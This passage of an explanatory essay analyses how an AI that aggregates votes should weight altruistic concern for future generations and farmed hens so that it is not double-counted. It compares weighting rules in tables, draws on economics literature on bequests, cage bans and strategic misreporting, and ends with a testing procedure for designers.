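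Nesje emphasises that all of this extra weight comes from living people's altruism. A designer who adopts the 0.9% rate and then adds a direct term for future people counts that altruism twice. If she uses savings to estimate how much altruism to remove from the votes, she will subtract only 0.4 and leave the other 0.1 in.

In Nesje's model, people save as much privately as they would choose to save together if they care about other families only through the adults alive today. Suppose a woman wants her neighbours to have whatever they want, including for their children, but has no separate concern for those children. Her neighbours' saving already gives their children the weight she would choose. A designer who asks about future generations should therefore ask specifically about other people's descendants.

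Concern for strangers can also break Eden's condition. If each of a million people values her own child at 0.5 and every other child at 0.000001, each child gets a total weight of about 1.5 from the generation before. That is more than the designer's 0.9, so altruism no longer drops out. Because the total is also above 1, each generation counts for more than the last, and the AI's sum over an endless future has no finite value.

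### Counting only how future lives go

The simplest fix is to base the direct term on future people's self-regarding welfare rather than their total utility. The direct term for generation 2 then becomes 0.81s₂ instead of 0.81V₂, which leaves out what those people will want for their own children. The AI then needs to predict only how well people's lives will go in 2100, not how generous they will be.

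This doesn't affect the altruism of living voters, which needs its own correction. The designer can make either change or both:

| Design | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| Altruism removed from living voters only | 1 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Direct term on self-regarding welfare only | 1 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
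| Both changes | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Removing altruism from the votes is enough for hens, but it leaves most of the problem here, because later generations still gain weight from the altruism of people who come before them but can't vote yet. The repair alone reduces the weight of distant generations but leaves the voters' children with a weight of 1.4. Together, the two changes give the weights the designer chose and the same ranking that Eden's planner reaches by counting all the dead. They also prevent the AI from abandoning its plans, because each generation has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, whoever is alive.

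Millner considers a mother paternalistic if she ignores how much her children's wellbeing depends on the lives of their own children. He says the same of anyone who cares about future societies but ignores how much people in those societies will care about their descendants. One possible objection to an AI that counts only how future people's own lives go is that it is paternalistic by this standard too.

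The objection has little force if the direct weights fall more slowly than parents' concern. An objective with both changes is mathematically the same as

V₀ + 0.4V₁ + 0.36V₂ + 0.324V₃ + …

where the utilities still include all of everyone's altruism. For example, generation 1's welfare gets 0.5 from its parents and 0.4 from its own utility, which makes 0.9. Caplin and Leahy derived weights of this form. The AI can be said to respect future people's concern for their children and simply give their total utility a smaller weight than 0.9. Since all these weights are positive, it will also never reject a policy that every generation prefers.

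The objection is stronger if the designer gives the future less weight than parents do. Suppose she gives each generation 0.3 times the direct weight of the one before, and a policy lowers the welfare of the living by 0.4 and raises their children's by 1. The living value their children's gain at 0.5, so both generations want the policy. With both changes, the AI calculates −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and rejects it. As with the herd, she can avoid this by giving each generation at least as much direct weight, relative to the one before, as its parents would give it.

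None of these weights is enough to judge a policy that changes how many people are born. Eden warns that altruism may matter for such policies even if it drops out elsewhere, because how much people want children could affect the value of a larger population compared with a richer one. The direct term also raises the sum whenever the AI causes an additional person with positive welfare to exist, so the designer would have to decide whether creating a happy person is a benefit before applying the term to these policies.

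## Choosing a correction and testing it

A designer can also remove only part of the direct term or part of the voters' concern. She can leave the votes unchanged and add only the direct weight they don't supply, or she can keep the direct term and count a fraction of the voters' concern. The table compares these two rules with the earlier ones for an illustrative group of ten voters, who are all caring, all indifferent or all hostile. A hostile voter would give up 0.2 units of her own welfare to make the herd one unit worse off. The designer wants the herd to have a weight of 1.

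| Rule | Caring voters (0.5) | Indifferent voters (0) | Hostile voters (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count both | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Launder the votes and keep the direct term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count the votes only | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Add a direct term only for the shortfall | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Count a fifth of the concern, plus the direct term | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Under the shortfall rule, the direct term is

d = max(0, 1 − Σaᵢ)

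which is 0 with caring voters, 1 with indifferent ones and 3 with hostile ones. Under the last rule, the herd's total weight is 1 + 0.2Σaᵢ.

### What each rule takes a vote to be

A designer who counts both has to treat a voter's satisfied wish for the herd as a benefit to the voter, in addition to the herd's own benefit. The economist Louis Kaplow defends this view for bequests. According to Boadway and Cuff's *Tax treatment of bequests when donor benefits are discounted* (2015), he argues that people who choose to leave money must gain from it, so their gain should count. The economists Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees reply that this counts the heir's benefit twice. Mirrlees compares a bequest to saving for one's own old age, where nobody would count the saver's satisfaction today on top of what she later spends. Boadway and Cuff add that some people give out of duty and end up worse off,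 so a gift doesn't prove that the giver gained.

Laundering suits a designer who uses votes to measure how well each voter's own life is going. Counting only the votes suits a designer who treats them as judgements about what the AI should do and will accept those judgements even if the herd's weight is −2.

The shortfall rule also treats votes as judgements, but lets voters decide only how far to go beyond a minimum. Decerf and Maniquet (2021), in *Fair Inheritance Taxation*, study a similar pair of principles: children should not suffer because their parents lack altruism, and parents should be free to choose what they leave. They find that only one social welfare function satisfies both. A designer who fears callous voters but doesn't mind generous ones would choose the shortfall rule, but it doesn't help a designer who thinks 5 is too much.

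Counting a fifth of the voters' concern makes sense if that fifth is part of their own welfare, as in the earlier example based on Ng. A designer who picks a fifth only as a compromise has no reason to count a fifth rather than a third.

### When extra concern changes nothing

Suppose each of the ten voters has a concern of 0.05 for the herd, so the votes give the herd 0.5 and the shortfall rule sets the direct term to another 0.5. If a campaign then doubles everyone's concern to 0.1, the votes give the herd 1 and the direct term drops to 0. The total is still 1, so the AI makes the same decisions as before, even though every voter now cares twice as much about the herd.

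Voters who understand this can leave the herd's protection to the direct term. They have a reason to if the AI also normalises each voter's weights to add up to 1. A voter who reports her concern of 0.05 for the herd keeps a weight of about 0.95 on her own welfare, but if she claims to be indifferent, she keeps a weight of 1 and the herd loses nothing. If all ten voters do this, the AI will record that none of them cares about the herd.

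Something similar may happen when a government takes over a task that shoppers were paying for. Lusk and Norwood report that before California's cage ban, cage-free and organic eggs often cost twice as much as conventional ones. They expected the premium to shrink once cage-free eggs became standard, which would hurt the farmers who had switched early. But they also cite evidence that demand for these eggs rose in the months before the vote, probably because the debate taught people how farmers keep hens. Public action can therefore increase private concern as well as replace it.

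Suppose an AI estimates voters' concern for hens from what they buy, and then bans cages. Shoppers can no longer choose between caged and uncaged eggs, so they stop paying a premium for uncaged ones. If the AI reads the missing premium as indifference, its estimate of the caring voters' concern falls from 5 to 0. An AI that counts only votes would then conclude that the ban costs money and helps nobody, and would repeal it. The designer can prevent this by continuing to ask voters about the hens after the ban, instead of relying on their purchases.

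### What a partial discount changes

Boadway and Cuff give the satisfaction that parents get from leaving a bequest a weight δ between 0 and 1. In their simplest case, the government adds up the welfare of parents and children and doesn't care how equally it is spread. Moving a dollar from parent to child leaves their combined consumption unchanged, so a bequest adds only δ times the parent's satisfaction. The government then does best by subsidising bequests until parents wouldn't want to leave any more, and this is true whether δ is 1 or 0.01. (Boadway and Cuff write that at exactly 0 the government would reduce bequests to nothing, but their equation then holds at any price, so the government has no preference.)

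If the government leaves the children's welfare out of its sum, the best price for a parent is 1/δ, as long as δ isn't so low that the parent stops giving. At a δ of 0.5, the parent should pay $2 for every dollar that reaches the child. So halving the weight of people's altruism may have a large effect on a decision or none, depending on what else is in the sum.

The same is true for the herd. If the voters care about the herd, a policy that gives it one unit and takes a total of 0.8 from them passes whether the AI counts all, a fifth or none of their concern. A policy that takes 3 from them passes only if the AI counts more than two fifths. The right fraction also depends on the size of the electorate. With a million voters who each have a concern of 0.001, counting a fifth gives the herd a weight of 201.

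Discounting altruism also changes how well off altruists appear. Suppose two voters each have 100 units, and one gives 20 to a hen sanctuary and gets satisfaction worth 30 from doing so. An AI that counts all of that satisfaction puts her at 110, while one that launders her vote, and so ignores it, puts her at 80. This doesn't affect how an AI that simply adds up welfare divides money between the two voters. But an AI that favours the worse off would take money from her if it put her at 110 and give her money if it put her at 80. It would treat the two voters alike only if it counted two thirds of her satisfaction. The government in Boadway and Cuff's model faces the same problem. When it gives full weight to donors' altruism, it taxes bequests partly to shift money from donors to non-donors.

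Discounting is easy in their model because they assume that a parent's satisfaction from giving is a separate amount added to the rest of her utility. Without that assumption, they say, it isn't obvious what her utility would be once the government leaves out the bequest.

### Hostile voters

A designer may want to remove voters' hostility but keep their kindness. If the voters are hostile, this raises the herd's weight from −1 to 1 when both the votes and the direct term are counted, and from −2 to 0 when only the votes are counted. But the argument from double counting doesn't justify treating hostility and kindness differently, because both concern a life that the direct term already covers.

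She therefore needs another reason to reject a wish for the herd to suffer. If she added a direct term because she judges the herd's welfare to be good in itself, she can reject the wish because it contradicts that judgement, much as Goodin would exclude a preference that some people should get less consideration. A designer who counts only votes can't easily give this reason, because she has left voters to decide whether the herd matters. She would have to rule out some of their answers, which brings her close to the shortfall rule.

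The shortfall rule doesn't remove the effect of hostility either. If five voters care at 0.5 and five are hostile at −0.2, the votes give the herd 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the rule adds nothing. The hostile voters have lowered the herd's total from 2.5 to 1.5, though they can't push it below 1.

Hostility can also be hard to recognise. In Lusk and Norwood's auction, a few participants preferred cages, and the researchers recorded their bids as negative, with the lowest at −$4.90 for 1,000 hens. But hens in an aviary have less protection from injury by other hens, so some of these bidders may have been trying to help. Deleting their bids as spiteful could remove altruists who disagreed about what is good for hens. The designer should ask such voters whether they would still want cages if the hens were clearly worse off in them.

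Removing negative values also biases the total when the estimates contain errors. Suppose a million voters are indifferent to the herd, but the AI overestimates the weight that half of them give it by 0.001 and underestimates the other half by the same amount. The errors cancel out if the AI sums every estimate. If it deletes the negative ones, the herd gains a weight of 500 from these voters.

### Voters who adapt their answers

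Only the voter knows how much she cares, and Farhi and Werning likewise treat parents' altruism as private information in their theory of estate taxes. A voter who knows how the AI will use her answer may change it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies strategyproofness, a standard requirement from economics, to this problem. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get an outcome she truly prefers by misreporting her preferences.

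Laundering is not strategyproof when voters care about the herd. Under the earlier policy, each of the ten voters loses 1 and the herd gains 3. The AI rejects this policy although all the voters want it. If each voter reports a loss of only 0.2, the AI calculates −2 + 3 = 1 and approves. The voters get the policy they wanted, and the AI's records understate their total loss by 8.

The voters could also present their concern as self-interest, for example by saying that cage-free eggs taste better. If all ten hide their whole concern this way, their supposedly self-regarding votes give the herd 5. Laundering and the rule that counts a fifth each then add a direct term of 1. The shortfall rule adds the same amount because it registers no altruism. The herd gets 6 under all three rules, the same as counting both. A blind tasting would catch false claims about taste, but the designer has no such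 test for a voter who says that thinking about caged hens makes her enjoy breakfast less.

Asking people only about their own lives doesn't remove the motive to lie. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) points out that an altruist may lie to increase other people's welfare even if her own stays the same or falls. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) studies procedures that must give people no reason to lie even when they want to help or harm one another. A designer also can't count on kind voters to reach a good result by themselves. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* proves that if everyone acts strategically for others' benefit, no mechanism can guarantee even the mildest form of efficiency.

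Some procedures give voters no reason to lie, but they don't suit a cage ban. Mori cites a theorem by Le Breton and Sen for choices in which each person has her own separate outcome. For such choices, a rule is strategyproof only if everyone decides her own outcome. That isn't possible with a cage ban, which changes the price of eggs for everybody. Under a random dictatorship, the AI draws one voter and does what she wants. She has no reason to lie, but the hens' fate then depends on who is drawn.

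Drawing one person at random is a better way to measure concern, and Lusk and Norwood used this method in their auction. They assigned about 25 people to each session, then drew one person and one of three numbers of hens, so each bid had about a 1 in 75 chance of counting. If the drawn bid was higher than a secret price, the bidder paid that price and the hens moved out of cages. Bidding too high could make her pay more than the move was worth to her, and bidding too low could make her miss a price she would gladly have paid. Lusk and Norwood note that exaggerating therefore had some expected cost.

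An AI could measure concern in the same way, by letting a randomly drawn voter decide how a small farm houses its hens, partly at her own expense. But if voters know that their average answer will also set national policy, a small chance of having to pay may not be enough to make them answer honestly.

### How errors affect each rule

Honest mistakes can do as much damage as lies. In this illustration, the ten voters' true concern is 0.5 each, and the AI's estimate is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6:

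| Rule | Estimate 0.4 | Estimate 0.5 | Estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launder by asking voters only about their own lives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launder by subtracting the estimate from each vote | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count a fifth by subtracting four fifths of the estimate | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Add a direct term only for the shortfall | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first row stays at 1 because the AI never uses its estimate of altruism. This works only if voters leave the herd out when they describe their own lives. If each includes 0.1 of her concern for the herd in her answer, the total is 2, and the designer can't detect the error from the estimate.

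Counting both and counting only the votes don't need an estimate either, so they stay at 6 and 5. The shortfall rule seems just as safe here only because these voters' concern is far above the minimum. If their true concern were 0.05 and the AI estimated 0.1, it would add no direct term and the herd would get 0.5, half of what the designer intended.

Mistaking hostile voters for indifferent ones is worse. The shortfall rule then adds a direct term of 1 instead of 3, so the herd's weight is −1. Both rules that subtract an estimate also give −1, because the estimate is zero.

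### A procedure for designers

1. Write down the intended weight and the reason for it before looking at the votes. Public opinion alone is a weak basis for an exact number. Equal weight was the most common answer in Johansson-Stenman's survey, but Faunalytics' *Making Space For Animals In Conventional Welfare Economics* reports that a detailed analysis of the responses implies a lower weight for animals. In an American telephone survey that Lusk and Norwood describe, people were evenly split between ending the suffering of one human and that of about 11,500 farm animals.

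2. Measure the herd's actual total weight with paired test cases, using changes as large as those the AI will decide on.

3. Choose a rule that fits what the votes represent. If the rule treats hostility differently from altruism, write down a separate reason for that.

4. Test the rule on caring, indifferent, hostile and mixed electorates. Then double the number of voters, and repeat the tests with voters who present their concern as self-interest.

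5. Record which verdicts change. For the policy that gives the herd one unit and costs voters 0.8, laundering and the shortfall rule approve with all three electorates in the first table. Counting only the votes approves with caring voters alone, and the other two rules approve unless the voters are hostile. Include a policy that takes one unit from the herd and changes nothing else. With hostile voters, an AI that counts both or only the votes will approve it.
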